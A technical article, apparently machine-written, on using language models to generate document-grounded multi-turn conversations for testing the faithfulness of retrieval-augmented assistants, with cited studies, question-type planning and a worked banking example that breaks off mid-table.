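# Using a strong language model to write document-grounded conversations for factuality tests

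## What a document-grounded conversation is, and why models are used to write them

A document-grounded conversation, which some researchers call a knowledge-grounded dialogue, is an exchange between a user and an assistant in which the assistant's answers should be based on a known set of documents. The documents might be a company's help pages, medical guidance or part of Wikipedia, and the assistant is now almost always a language model. Developers use these conversations to test whether an assistant's answers are faithful to its sources, because they can check each answer against the documents. Often a strong language model also writes the test conversations.

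Many of the assistants under test use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search step finds short passages in the documents and a model uses them to answer.

### Two turns about a bridge

Suppose the assistant has this passage in front of it: "The Forth Bridge carries a railway across the Firth of Forth in Scotland. Work began in 1882 and the bridge opened in March 1890." A user asks when the Forth Bridge opened, and the assistant answers March 1890. One user message together with the reply to it makes a turn. The user opens a second turn with "And how long did it take to build?", and the assistant might reply in any of these ways:

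| Reply | Does the passage support it? | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|
| About eight years. | Yes | Yes |
| About eight years, to a design by John Fowler and Benjamin Baker. | Only the first half | Yes |
| About five years. | No | No |

An answer is faithful if the passages support it, and factual if it is true of the world, whatever the passages contain. The reply that names the engineers is factual, since Fowler and Baker did design the bridge, but it is unfaithful because the names came from the model's training. Conversely, if a misprint in the passage put the opening in 1980, the answer "about ninety-eight years" would be faithful but false.

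In the example, "And how long did it take to build?" is a non-standalone question because it doesn't name the bridge, so a search engine that receives only those words can't look for it. "Who paid for it?" would be an unanswerable question, and the right reply is that the documents don't cover it. The reference answer is the one the test's author stores as correct, in this case "about eight years".

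Definitions vary a little. In *MTRAG*, Katsis, Rosenthal and colleagues let an answer rest on earlier turns as well as on passages, which is sensible unless an earlier turn is wrong. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) object to measuring hallucination (their word for unsupported output) against supplied text, because the result partly reflects how well a model obeys the instruction to use nothing else. That objection is fair for research on how prone models are to making things up, but a company that wants its assistant to stick to the current refund policy cares about that obedience.

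Fan and colleagues also give a good reason to check the content of answers and not just their sources. On research questions, web search cut the share of GPT-5.2's claims with a bad reference from 28.1% to 6.4%, but 51.6% of the claims still failed the check of whether the source supported their content.

### Why single questions are not enough

A test made of self-contained questions would miss most of what makes conversation hard, though it would be much simpler to build. In one exchange from *CoQA* (Reddy, Chen and Manning, 2018), the questioner asks whether a woman expects visitors on her birthday, then how many, and then "Who?" In a sample of 150 questions from that corpus, only 30.5% made sense without the earlier turns.

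Questions also depend on earlier answers. In another CoQA conversation, the answer to a question about a candidate's opponent was Ken Cuccinelli, and the next question was which party Cuccinelli belongs to. If the answer had been "a Republican candidate", as it could also have been, nobody would have asked that. So a tester can't ask a new assistant a later question on its own. Testers usually supply a conversation prefix, meaning the earlier turns plus the latest user message, and have the system under test (the assistant being evaluated) write the next reply.

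A RAG system's search also has to follow the conversation, because the relevant passages change as the user moves on. Katsis and colleagues found that the top five search results contained 89% of the relevant passages for opening questions and 47% for later ones. In *MTRAG-UN*, a newer set of human-written conversations by Rosenthal, Katsis and colleagues (2026), 45.7% of the questions used to test search could not be understood without the earlier turns. Having a model rewrite those questions to be self-contained raised the share of relevant passages found from 39% to 52%.

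*Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (Handa and Azad, 2026) compares asking a question in a single message with spreading it over a conversation. Handa and Azad split 750 questions, each needing several facts to answer, into clues. A user simulator (a model that plays the user and reacts to the assistant's replies) then revealed one clue per message. Averaged over ten language models and seven search methods, answer quality (F1, a measure of word overlap with the reference answer) was 11.7% lower in the conversations when each search used all the user's messages so far, and 16.3% lower when it used only the latest. The scoring favored the conversations because it counted the best answer given at any point.

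Some of that loss comes from rewording the questions rather than spreading them over several turns. When Handa and Azad put all the clues into a single message, the rewording alone caused much of the loss for some search methods. The most important result for testing is that the methods' ranking changed. The method with the best score on whole questions lost the most points in conversation, and two methods that scored 45.4 and 44.4 on whole questions lost 6.0 and 3.7 points. A developer could have learned little from the whole-question scores about which of those two to trust over several turns.

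The gap between single-turn and multi-turn performance varies by model and task. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) reported an average drop of 39% across six kinds of task with no search step. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) still found an average drop of 36 percentage points when a task was spread over turns, but in coding, GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek-V4 kept at least 85% accuracy in every multi-turn condition.

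Fan and colleagues found that between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first reply appeared again later in the conversation. In coding conversations, by contrast, later turns had fewer hallucinations, apparently because the requests narrowed from "build X" to "fix this function".

Repetition alone doesn't prove that the early error caused the later one. In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) came closer to a causal test by replaying nearly 3,000 finished conversations with the same user messages but with every earlier assistant reply replaced by the word "Acknowledged". On tasks with a right or wrong outcome, 50.9% of the failed conversations succeeded when replayed, and 14.7% of the successful ones failed. Some of those reversals are surely noise, because repeat runs of selected edits did not always agree. Still, an assistant's earlier replies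 affect its later ones, and they can help as well as hurt.

Part of this evidence is somewhat circular, because the case for testing with conversations rests in large part on conversations that models wrote. In Handa and Azad's study, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, played the user and revealed clues in a fixed order. Real people may not reveal the parts of a question that way.

### What earlier corpora asked of their writers

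Before 2025, people wrote most corpora of this kind, usually crowd workers who took small paid tasks through an online marketplace. For CoQA, Reddy and colleagues paired a questioner with an answerer and let both read the passage. The answerer highlighted the evidence and edited it into a natural answer. The dataset has 127,000 questions in 8,000 conversations.

*QuAC* (Choi, He and colleagues, 2018) hid the text from the person asking questions. A "student" saw a section's title and the article's opening paragraph, and tried to learn the rest from a "teacher" who could reply only with excerpts. In QuAC, 20.2% of the questions have no answer in the text, compared with 1.3% in CoQA, where the questioner could see the passage. The hidden text is probably the main reason for the difference, since people looking at a passage rarely ask about what it leaves out. A language model that writes questions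 with the passage in its prompt is in the same position as the CoQA questioner.

Dinan, Roller and colleagues (2018) designed *Wizard of Wikipedia* for good conversation more than question answering. One speaker, the "wizard", read paragraphs from a search of Wikipedia, picked a sentence and built an engaging reply on it for a curious "apprentice". The wizard could also reply without picking a sentence, and both speakers mixed facts with personal feelings. The 22,311 dialogues are therefore pleasant to read but awkward to use for measuring faithfulness.

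*doc2dial* (Feng, Wan and colleagues, 2020) planned the course of each dialogue from the structure of a document and had crowd workers write the turns. *MultiDoc2Dial* (Feng, Wan and colleagues, 2021) cut those dialogues into segments and joined segments about different documents. Crowd workers then rewrote over 6,000 turns that no longer made sense in their new context. Of the resulting 4,796 conversations, 3,848 move between documents midway, as real enquiries do, and the rest stay with one document. *MultiDoc2Dial* left out the unanswerable questions.

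Some of these corpora were later reused to test general-purpose models. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a broad test suite, uses QuAC by choosing a question at random from a conversation and supplying at least two earlier question–answer pairs as the prefix.

### Why developers turned to models

Writing these conversations by hand is slow and expensive. Choi and colleagues paid an average of $0.33 per question, or roughly $32,000 for 98,407 questions, before the extra answers for the test set. Each conversation in MTRAG took a skilled annotator 30 to 60 minutes. A large developer can afford that once, but would have to pay again for every new collection of documents. A bank that wants to test an assistant on its own terms and conditions gets very little from 8,000 conversations about children's stories and news articles.

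Real conversations would be better material, but hardly anyone outside the companies that run AI assistants can access them. People tell these systems about their illnesses, debts and employers' secrets, so there is good reason to keep the logs private. Ginn, Pauk and colleagues note in *A First Step towards Dialog Simulation with Grounded Dialog Graphs* that few transcripts of real people seeking information from AI assistants are public.

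Public test sets also become less useful as they age. Anything on the open web, including a test's questions and reference answers, can end up in a model's training data, and a high score may then reflect memory. Leakage is hard to prove directly because developers seldom disclose what they train on, but Handa and Azad's results are indirect evidence of it. Without any documents, their ten models averaged an F1 of 23 on whole questions from public benchmarks, against about 44 with a search step. The models may have memorised the test items or used general knowledge, but either one lets a model answer correctly while ignoring the passage, so the distinction hardly matters for a test of faithfulness. CoQA is also long saturated, according to Ginn and colleagues, meaning that models already score about as high as the test allows.

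This is why having a strong model write the conversations is appealing. The model that writes them is the generator, a word many papers use instead for the part of a RAG system that produces answers. Turning documents into dialogue predates today's models; dialog inpainting did it for Wikipedia articles in 2022. A generator can produce thousands of conversations about any documents a developer has, without including any real user's words. It helps less with leakage, because the questions in a new conversation about an old Wikipedia article still depend on facts that the system under test may have memorized.

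### Training on generated conversations and testing with them

Developers use generated conversations to train models and to test them, and early interest was mostly in training. Lee, Gunasekara and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Document Grounded Multi-Turn Synthetic Dialog Generation*, had the open model Mixtral 8x7B write both the users' questions and the assistant's answers. Human annotators checked 294 of the dialogues and judged 73.1% of the answers correct. Despite this low rate, training on the generated conversations gave Merlinite-7B, a small open model, an F1 of 0.394 on QuAC, compared with 0.367 after training on QuAC's own human-written conversations. The researchers then used Mixtral as a model judge, a language model that grades answers or conversations, to remove answers it graded as wrong, which raised the QuAC score only slightly, to 0.397.

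Training on generated data gave clearly worse results in one case, CoQA's short reference answers, where Llama 2 13B scored 0.811 after training on human data and 0.669 after training on filtered generated data. The cause is probably style, because the model trained on generated data recovered slightly more of the words in the reference answers but evidently added extra words.

Training can tolerate many wrong answers. Each example changes the model slightly, and over thousands of examples the model learns what they share, such as the habit of looking in the passages for the answer. Scattered mistakes don't add up in this way because they have no common pattern. The trained model is also tested separately, which should reveal any damage.

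Nothing stands behind a test in that way. Let *e* be the share of questions whose reference answer is wrong, *a* the system's accuracy on the remaining questions, and *s* the share of the wrong reference answers that the system happens to reproduce. Then

score = (1 − *e*) × *a* + *e* × *s*

With the error rate from Lee and colleagues, *e* = 0.269, a system that never makes a mistake scores 73.1%. A system that gets only 80% of the sound questions right but repeats 60% of the generator's mistakes scores higher, at 74.6%. The second system's numbers are invented, but the situation is plausible because a model from the generator's own family may well misread a passage in the same way.

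Today's generators should make far fewer mistakes than Mixtral did, but even small error rates matter once the systems under test are good. Fan and colleagues point to SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, an estimated 3% of which are faulty. GPT-5 with web search and reasoning scores 95.1% on it, which leaves about two points for a better system to gain.

The human corpora have stricter standards for evaluation data than for training data. Reddy and colleagues collected three additional answers to every development and test question, but none for training questions. About 12% of their data came from a single worker playing both parts, and they put all of it in the training set. Choi and colleagues had one reference answer per training question and five per test question, and excluded roughly the noisiest tenth of questions from scoring.

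Mistakes in a generated test can cause problems even when the test doesn't use a reference answer. If the generator writes a false reply in the second turn, that reply stays in the prefix for every later question, and the system under test has to continue from it as though it had made the error itself.

Training and testing also require different kinds of conversation. Ginn and colleagues consider real exchanges between people and assistants too fragmented and incoherent to train a better assistant on, but a test should reflect them because the assistant will have to handle them in use. A corpus of tidy, fluent, well-informed questions can therefore be excellent for training but misleading as a test, even if every reference answer is correct. A developer needs to know when an assistant that is faithful in 90% of its turns on a generated test will be about as faithful with real customers or,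 failing that, when the better of two assistants on the test will also be the better one in use.

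## Choosing the documents and planning what users ask

The choice of documents limits what a test can detect. If a developer supplies the Wikipedia article on the Forth Bridge and asks when the bridge opened, almost any assistant will answer "March 1890" with or without the article, so a correct answer doesn't show whether the assistant used it.

In *Generating Leakage-Free Benchmarks for Robust RAG Evaluation*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5 without documents on three older sets of questions that require combining several facts. It correctly answered 50% of the questions from HotpotQA, 63% from 2WikiMultihopQA and 75% from QASC (which is multiple choice, so some of that is guessing). Supplying the right documents raised the QASC score by only 18 points, to 93%.

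Memorised answers also hide differences between systems. On HotpotQA, GPT-5 scored between 84% and 87% with each of four search methods supplying passages. When Liu and colleagues replaced the names in the questions and documents with unfamiliar ones, the scores ranged from 30% to 47%. There were only 74 questions and the top two methods were two questions apart, but the gap between best and worst is harder to dismiss as chance. GPT-5's accuracy with the right documents in the prompt also fell, from 84% to 43%, probably both because it had been relying on memory even when it had the documents and because the renaming damaged some of the questions.

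### Private, recent and invented documents

Private documents avoid most of this problem. A bank's internal guidance for branch staff has probably never been on the open web. Its public pages are riskier, although an old copy in the training data can be useful. If the fee for using a card abroad rose last month and the assistant quotes the old fee, it has relied on memory, unless the old page is still in the collection.

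A public corpus can instead consist of documents published after the training cut-off of the system under test, the date its training data ends. *YourBench* (2025), an open-source tool that writes test questions from any documents, came with 7,368 public documents published after March 1, 2025. That date suited the models of the time, but newer models may have trained on the same documents, so such a collection needs replacing about as often as the models do. Recent documents also repeat old facts that the system may already know. For example, a story from last week about repairs to the Forth Bridge may well mention that it opened in 1890.

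Another option is to invent the documents. In *RAGEval*, Zhu, Luo and colleagues (2024) had a model summarise real documents into a schema, a list of the kinds of facts such documents contain. They filled in the schema with made-up details, and GPT-4o turned the result into financial reports, legal documents and medical records and wrote questions about them. Memory won't help the tested model much when the company it is asked about is invented, and the designer knows the facts behind every document. But such a test can measure only faithfulness to the document, because claims about an invented company can't be checked against the world. Model-written documents are also likely to be tidier than real ones, such as a bank's terms and conditions.

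### Asking the questions without the documents

Whatever the documents are, the developer can ask the system under test each planned question with search switched off and no passages in the prompt. If the system answers a question correctly, that question can't show whether the system uses the documents.

The details of this check matter. Liu and colleagues asked each question three times and rejected it if any reply contained the right answer. *RECON* (2026), a test of how AI agents use long-term memory, asked three models 1,604 questions and removed the 190 (11.8%) that at least two of them got right. It instructed the models to decline when they weren't confident, and counted refusals as wrong answers.

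A model that guesses randomly on a yes/no question will be right at least once in three independent tries 87.5% of the time, so the rule from Liu and colleagues could discard most yes/no questions even if the model knew none of the answers. Under *RECON*'s rule, guessing would still remove half of them, which is a good reason to let models decline to answer.

The check also has to use the models being tested. Liu and colleagues built and filtered their questions with GPT-4o-mini, and stronger models could still answer between 1% and 17% of them without documents. A developer comparing several assistants should run the check on all of them and drop any question that at least one can answer, so that every assistant faces the same test. Telling the generator to avoid familiar facts is not enough. When Liu and colleagues tried that, GPT-5 could still answer 19% to 39% of the questions from memory.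 One question was about the nationality of the director of *Pan's Labyrinth*.

A follow-up question such as "What about cash withdrawals?" makes no sense without the earlier turns, but those turns may also contain the answer. It is therefore safest to run the check on a self-contained version of each planned question before writing the conversation.

Questions that a system can answer from memory can still be useful. *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026) kept only such questions for its analysis of whether passages override what a model already knows. If the developer alters a passage so that it supports a different answer, they can tell from the reply whether the system used the passage or its memory.

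### Linked pages and passages

Conversations that move from one subject to another need documents that belong together. For the banking and telecoms parts of MTRAG-UN, Rosenthal and colleagues started from seed pages on several companies' websites and collected the pages around them, more than 4,000 documents for each sector. Using related pages probably made search harder. The top five search results contained 32% of the relevant passages for banking and 39% for telecoms, compared with an average of 52% in the other domains. Rosenthal and colleagues point to longer documents, denser links and companies with very similar pages as reasons. A bank that tests its assistant on its own website will also have very similar pages if it offers six savings accounts on nearly identical terms.

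The developer then has to cut the documents into passages, because the search step returns passages rather than whole documents. Lee and colleagues used passages of up to 512 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), with an overlap of 100 tokens between neighbours. The overlap turns a 2,000-token document into five passages instead of four, but it keeps any stretch of up to 100 tokens whole in at least one passage. Without it, a cut could separate a fee from the sentence about who pays it.

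*YourBench* splits documents by meaning instead. Once a passage has reached a minimum length, the tool ends it where two neighbouring sentences differ enough in meaning, or where another sentence would make it too long. For questions that need several passages, it joins passages picked at random from the same document. Random passages from a bank's terms and conditions will often be unrelated, so it seems better to start with pages that share a link or a product.

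No single passage length suits every question. Zhu and colleagues gave a small model the same total amount of text, divided into passages of different lengths. For simple factual questions, ten passages of 256 tokens worked best. For questions that compare numbers, the model's answers covered 79% of the key points with twenty passages of 128 tokens, but only 63% with five passages of 512. With about 50 questions of each type, small differences mean little, but this 16-point gap is large.

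An assistant may have good reason to cut the documents differently from the test's author. If the test stores passage numbers as evidence, the assistant can find the right text and still get no credit. Zhu and colleagues avoid this by storing the supporting sentences and checking whether the search returned them. It also helps to record the settings used to choose and cut the documents. *RAGProbe* (2024), a tool for testing RAG applications, has a schema that specifies how to pick documents, where to cut them, how much the pieces overlap and which pieces to write questions from. Its example is random sampling, which gives every page the same chance of being chosen, although real users' questions are rarely spread so evenly.

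### What kinds of question to plan

A generator given only a document and an instruction to write a question tends to repeat itself. In *Generating Diverse Q&A Benchmarks for RAG Evaluation with DataMorgana* (Filice, Karnin and colleagues, 2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 2,019 questions about coronavirus papers this way, and 92% of them shared a four-word sequence with another question in the set. The figure was 37% for questions that biomedical experts had written about the same papers.

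Planning the types of question in advance helps. Lee and colleagues used one set of types for opening questions and another for later turns. The examples here are for a bank's assistant:

| Turn | Type | What the user wants | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Direct | Something the document states | "What does it cost to use my card abroad?" |
| First | Comparative | A comparison of two things | "Is an overdraft cheaper on the Plus account or the Basic one?" |
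| First | Aggregate | Information from several places | "What charges could I face on a two-week trip to the US?" |
| First | Unanswerable | Something the documents don't cover | "Will the overseas fee go down next year?" |
| Later | Follow-up | More on the same subject | "What about cash withdrawals?" |
| Later | Clarification | To resolve an ambiguity | "Does that mean I pay the fee twice?" |
| Later | Correction | To clear up a misunderstanding | "No, I meant my credit card." |

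The types for first turns describe what kind of answer the question needs, while the types for later turns describe how the question relates to earlier turns. A follow-up can also be comparative or unanswerable, so a plan should label each later question with both its answer type and its relation to earlier turns.

The prompt for corrections covers only users who correct their own earlier messages, while the definition also includes users who tell the assistant that its answer was wrong. This omission matters for faithfulness because the assistant should stand by the passage if its answer was right and go back to the passage if it was wrong.

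Getting the generator to write the intended type of question was surprisingly hard. When Lee and colleagues gave Mixtral three examples of a type, only about 5% of its questions were of that type. When they instead gave it no examples and told it to reason through the document first, over 90% were. For a comparative question, the model had to read the document, look for two things that could be compared on some criterion, and then write the question. If it found no such pair, it was to reply that no comparative question was possible.

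That option probably matters a good deal, because a page about a single account doesn't support a comparison, and a model that has to produce one anyway may invent a second account. The longer prompt also listed typical wordings, such as "How does A differ from B?", so the reasoning steps may not account for all of the improvement. Those wordings could also make the questions sound alike. Even with today's stronger generators, it is worth labelling a sample by hand to count how many questions match the plan.

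Unanswerable questions need the most care. Lee and colleagues had the model imagine a paragraph on the same topic that was unlikely to be in the neighbouring documents, and then ask about it. This works when the assistant sees only one document, but in a large collection another page may well contain the answer. Filice and colleagues left unanswerable questions out of their comparison of generators for this reason, and in MTRAG-S, the generated companion to MTRAG, the generator failed to produce truly unanswerable ones. A developer can check each candidate question by searching the whole collection and having a model judge read the results. It may be more reliable to start from a question with a known answer and remove every page that contains that answer, since the developer then only has to find the pages that repeat it.

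### Questions that assistants find hard

Rosenthal and colleagues designed MTRAG-UN around user messages that assistants handle badly. Annotators wrote 666 conversations averaging eight turns, and one turn from each became a task, with the earlier turns as context. In 28% of the tasks, the passages answer the question only partly or not at all, compared with 15% in the original MTRAG. Clarifications, in which the user has not understood the last answer or disagrees with it, make up 15% of the MTRAG-UN tasks. Only 8% are opening questions, which are easier.

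MTRAG-UN also includes underspecified questions, which lack the information needed to tell what the user means. For example, "What's the fee?" is underspecified if the bank charges several fees. If a question has two or three possible meanings, the assistant should briefly describe each one. With four to eight, the assistant should list them, and with more, it should ask which one the user means.

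Rosenthal and colleagues tested 13 open-weight models, using a model to judge their answers against reference answers. GPT-OSS-120B came first, scoring 0.76 when it received the relevant passages and 0.65 when it had to rely on search. The reference answers scored 0.96 and 0.92. However, GPT-OSS-120B was also the judge. On a score computed by formula from the same reference answers, its lead shrank to 0.46 against 0.45 with the relevant passages, and with search it was slightly behind two other models.

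The differences between types of question are more useful for planning a test. Most models did worse on unanswerable questions, though DeepSeek-V3 and the GPT-OSS models often admitted that they didn't know. Clarifications were harder than follow-ups. Every model did poorly on underspecified questions, usually because it picked one plausible reading and answered that, even though the prompt told it to ask for more information. The comparison left out the strongest closed models, so these results are a better guide to which questions are hard than to how well the best assistants now handle them.

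False-premise questions, one of the question types in *YourBench*, assume something the documents contradict. A customer might ask "Why did you scrap the overseas fee?" when the fee still applies. A good reply corrects the mistake instead of just saying the documents have no answer. The easiest way to plan one is to take a fact from a passage and have the user believe the opposite. The plan should record the original fact because the grader will need it.

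### Tools for setting the mix

DataMorgana, built by Filice and colleagues, lets the designer describe types of user and question in ordinary language and set a probability for each. For every question, it draws one type from each category, picks a document and combines them into a prompt. The model then writes three candidate questions with answers, and the tool filters them and keeps one. The default question categories cover whether the answer is a short fact, whether users mention their own situation, how they phrase the question, and whether they use the document's vocabulary. That makes 32 combinations, so with equal probabilities a set of 200 questions has only about six of each. Some combinations hardly make sense, such as a message that explains the user's situation in fewer than ten words, and the early version didn't rule them out.

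The question categories reduced repeated wording far more than the user types did. With both, 37% of the coronavirus questions shared a four-word sequence with another question. Removing the user types raised this to 40%, and removing the question categories raised it to 91%. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the prompts had one set of user types and four sets of question categories.

The vocabulary category addresses a weakness that Zhu and colleagues found in their own test. Keyword search retrieved more of the supporting text than three newer methods that match by meaning. They attribute this partly to questions that repeat keywords from the documents. Bank customers don't always know the word "overdraft", so a test in which they always use it will overstate how well keyword search works.

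Other teams have adapted DataMorgana. The organisers of the 2025 LiveRAG challenge used seven question categories and four types of user: novice, expert, researcher and journalist (*SIGIR 2025 -- LiveRAG Challenge Report*, 2025). One competing team generated 100 questions, half based on one document and half on two (*UiS-IAI@LiveRAG*, 2025). Filice, Horowitz and colleagues also tried the tool on private data from two government assistants, one for citizens and one for government employees (*Generating Q&A Benchmarks for RAG Evaluation in Enterprise Settings*, 2025).

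*YourBench* gives the designer less control. Its prompt suggests question types and difficulty levels but lets the model decide how many questions to write for each passage. It also pools questions from several models, so the choice of models affects the mix. Human annotators judged 96% of o3-mini's questions valid, but its questions were the least varied of any model's. Qwen2.5 32B wrote the most varied questions, and 81% of them were judged valid. *RAGEval* has seven fixed question types and gives the designer the most control over content, because the designer also decides what the documents contain.

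All three tools write separate questions, so the designer still has to plan how a conversation continues.

### A worked plan for 200 conversations

Suppose the bank wants 200 conversations and will score one turn in each, as MTRAG-UN does. The plan labels each conversation in three ways, and the numbers under each label add up to 200:

| Label | Value | Conversations | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer needed | Direct | 70 | The ordinary case, and a baseline for the others |
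| Answer needed | Comparative | 25 | Similar accounts are easy to confuse |
| Answer needed | Aggregate | 25 | The charges for one trip may be on several pages |
| Answer needed | Unanswerable | 40 | A strong temptation to make things up; 20% is between the shares in MTRAG and MTRAG-UN |
| Answer needed | Underspecified | 20 | Enough to expose an assistant that never asks what the user means |
| Answer needed | False premise | 20 | Customers remember old terms |
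| Place in conversation | Opening | 20 | Easier, so about as few as in MTRAG-UN |
| Place in conversation | Follow-up | 120 | The search has to keep up as the subject shifts |
| Place in conversation | Clarification | 40 | Harder than follow-ups in MTRAG-UN |
| Place in conversation | Correction | 20 | Ten users correct themselves and ten dispute a correct answer |
| Documents | One | 100 | Separates reading problems from search problems |
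| Documents | Two or more | 100 | Covers most comparisons and totals, and changes of subject |

The designer should pair the labels by hand, or at least rule out pairs that make no sense, instead of drawing each one independently.

The smaller groups can reveal only large failures. If an assistant is right 80% of the time, the 95% margin of error is about 6 percentage points for all 200 conversations, 12 for the 40 unanswerable questions and nearly 18 for a group of 20. A developer who cares most about false premises should include more questions that contain them and fewer direct questions.

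These shares deliberately include more hard questions than the bank's customers are likely to ask, so the overall average doesn't estimate performance in use. Suppose an assistant is right on only 50% of the unanswerable questions but 90% of the others. It scores 82% with this mix, but would score 88% if only 5% of real questions were unanswerable. The bank should therefore look at the score for each question type separately and, if it knows its real traffic, weight the types to match.

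The bank also needs more than 200 planned conversations, because some will fail the checks. In *YourBench*, about 85% of the generated questions were valid, and *RECON*'s memorisation check removed 11.8% of its questions. If both rates applied here, the bank would need about 270 plans to end up with 200 conversations. The memorisation check should remove fewer questions when the documents are private, but a conversation can go wrong in more places than a single question. Some types will also lose more conversations than others, so only conversations that have passed the checks should count towards each quota.

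## Writing the conversation turn by turn

A developer can have a model write the text of each planned conversation in several ways, which differ mainly in how much the model knows when it writes a question. If the prompt includes the answer, the question is easy to check, but real users don't know the answer when they ask.

### Filling in the missing questions

In dialog inpainting, the model writes only the questions. Dai, Chaganty and colleagues (2022), in *Dialog Inpainting*, compare the task to overhearing one side of a phone call. The document's sentences are what one speaker said, and the model guesses what an imagined reader asked before each of them. They write a conversation as a sequence of messages (u₁, u₂, …) and mark a missing message with ◇. A document with sentences s₁ to sₘ becomes this partial dialogue:

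(s_prompt, ◇, s₁, ◇, s₂, …, ◇, sₘ)

The opening message, s_prompt, is an invented greeting in which an assistant offers to answer questions about the document's title. It implicitly prompts the model to have the other speaker ask questions.

Dai and colleagues trained the model to recover one randomly hidden message at a time in existing dialogues. They minimised −log p(uₜ | the dialogue without uₜ), averaged over messages and summed over dialogues. The model therefore fills one gap at a time. For the Forth Bridge passage, it first gets (s_prompt, ◇, s₁), where s₁ describes the railway across the Firth of Forth, and might write "What is the Forth Bridge?" It then gets (s_prompt, û₁, s₁, ◇, s₂), where û₁ is the question the model just wrote and s₂ gives the dates, and might write "When was it built?"

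Every answer comes word for word from the document, so the generator can't invent one, but the document's next sentence doesn't always answer the question. Ginn and colleagues quote a generated conversation in which the user asks what is important about a village and is told its population at the 2006 census. Dai and colleagues had people rate conversations based on 200 passages. For the version of the generator trained on the most data, the raters found 25% of the questions incompletely answered, close to the 23% for OR-QuAC, a version of QuAC that adds a search step. The generated questions were more often vague, with 28% rated below "very specific", compared with 17% in OR-QuAC.

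One cause is that each sentence has to be a separate answer. In *Synthesizing Conversations from Unlabeled Documents using Automatic Response Segmentation*, Wu, Reddy and colleagues (2024) trained a model that can also leave out the question between neighbouring sentences, joining up to three of them into one answer. They also removed training questions that asked for "other interesting" facts, because the original model had learned to ask them. GPT-4, used as a judge, rated 22% of the new questions as incompletely answered, down from 38%. Human raters saw a smaller improvement, from 14% to 10%, on only 50 passages.

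The copied sentences also cause a problem when the conversations are used as tests, because they can lead the search to the right page. Dai and colleagues noticed this when training search models. The earlier turns contained exact sentences from the passage the search was meant to find, so a model could learn simply to match strings. They removed those sentences from the target passage. A tester can't change a bank's real pages, and would have to reword the earlier answers instead.

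### Several documents in one conversation

In *DocTalk*, Lee, Bonab and colleagues (2025) extended the idea to groups of up to three linked Wikipedia articles. They split the articles into paragraphs and trained a model to score how well one paragraph would follow another as the assistant's next reply. They then ordered all the paragraphs using a random walk weighted by those scores. Finally, Mistral 7B, a small open model, wrote a question for each paragraph.

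The resulting 730,707 conversations average 82 turns and switch documents about every three and a half turns. The walk has to use every paragraph, so those that fit poorly tend to come at the end. Lee, Bonab and colleagues suspect that this makes the later turns erratic. Training on only the first 30 turns of each conversation raised F1 on CoQA slightly, from 0.38 to 0.40.

The question prompt contained only the paragraph, without the earlier turns, so the model couldn't deliberately write a follow-up such as "What about cash withdrawals?" Such a corpus can test whether an assistant handles changes of subject, but it has few of the questions that depend on earlier turns, which make search hard in conversation.

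Lee, Bonab and colleagues also estimated costs at GPT-4 prices. Having the model write all 8 billion tokens would cost $80,000, excluding input. Having it write only the questions would cost $23,750, including $18,750 for reading the paragraphs. The saving matters for a training corpus of this size. But the cost per conversation falls only from 11 cents to 3, so a tester who needs 200 conversations would save about $15, which is little reason to accept awkward answers.

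### One prompt for the whole conversation

The simplest method is to put the documents and the plan into one prompt and ask for the finished conversation, with a reference answer and supporting passages for each turn. The model can then write early turns with later ones in mind, for example by preparing in turn 1 for a misunderstanding in turn 3. This is a good way to try out a plan before building anything more elaborate.

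The weakness is that one model writes both sides with the same information. It can write the user's question to suit a planned answer, and the user is unlikely to be confused by anything the assistant understands. With no search step, the assistant also never has to deal with irrelevant passages. Ginn and colleagues found that simply prompting a model for a dialogue tends to produce unnatural and unhelpful questions.

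A second pass can fix some of this. *Simulating Complex Multi-Turn Tool Calling Interactions in Stateless Execution Environments* (2026) describes ToolACE-MT, a system that writes a whole conversation about using software tools at once, then revises it repeatedly to add known kinds of difficulty. For document-grounded conversations, the revision could shorten "What is the fee for cash withdrawals abroad?" to "And for cash?", or add a customer's mistaken belief.

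The alternative is to give each role its own prompt. *SPASM* (2026), a framework for simulating dialogues between characters, proves that separate prompts can produce anything a single prompt can, since both roles can receive the same instructions. It also notes that more control doesn't guarantee better conversations. For a tester, the main benefit of separate prompts is that the two sides can have different information.

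### Two loops: one document, or a search after every question

Lee and colleagues, whose question types appear in the bank's plan, build the conversation one message at a time. Their simpler procedure uses a single document throughout:

```
history = empty
repeat n times:
    question = model(history, document)
    answer   = model(question, history, document)
    add question and answer to history
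```

The answer prompt has the model explain where it will look, answer, check that the answer agrees with the explanation, and copy out the supporting sentences. A tester should keep those sentences, because they make the reference answer much quicker to check.

Each question follows from the actual history, so it can build on the last answer. Mistakes can carry forward too. If the model misreads a fee in turn 1, the user in turn 2 may ask why the fee is so high. The conversation also stays within the document. Like CoQA's questioners, users rarely ask for something the document lacks, unless the plan calls for an unanswerable question.

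The second procedure adds a search after every question:

```
question = opening question written from one document
passages = search(question)
answer   = model(question, passages)
history  = question, answer
repeat n − 1 times:
    question = model(history, passages)
    found    = search(question, history)
    add to passages whatever in found is new
    answer   = model(question, history, passages)
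    add question and answer to history
```

After the first turn, the model writes each question before the search for that question runs, so it has seen only the passages from earlier turns. It can ask about something those passages mention but don't explain, and the new search may find the explanation in another document. The conversation can then move between documents without anyone choosing them in advance.

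### Three turns at the bank

Suppose the bank's collection includes these passages, and each search returns two:

- **P1, card charges:** "We charge 2.75% when you use your debit card outside the UK."
- **P2, travelling with your card:** "You can use your card in shops and cash machines in most countries."
- **P3, cash machines abroad:** "Each withdrawal costs £1.50 on top of the 2.75% fee. Different charges apply to Plus accounts."
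- **P4, Plus account:** "You won't pay the 2.75% fee abroad. The £1.50 charge for cash withdrawals still applies."
- **P5, lost cards:** "Call us at any time if you lose your card abroad."

The model writes the opening question from the card charges page, and the loop continues like this:

| Turn | User's question | Search returns | Passages held | Assistant's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | What does it cost to use my card abroad? | P1, P2 | P1, P2 | There's a 2.75% fee. |
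| 2 | What about cash withdrawals? | P1, P3 | P1, P2, P3 | You pay £1.50 each time, plus the 2.75%. |
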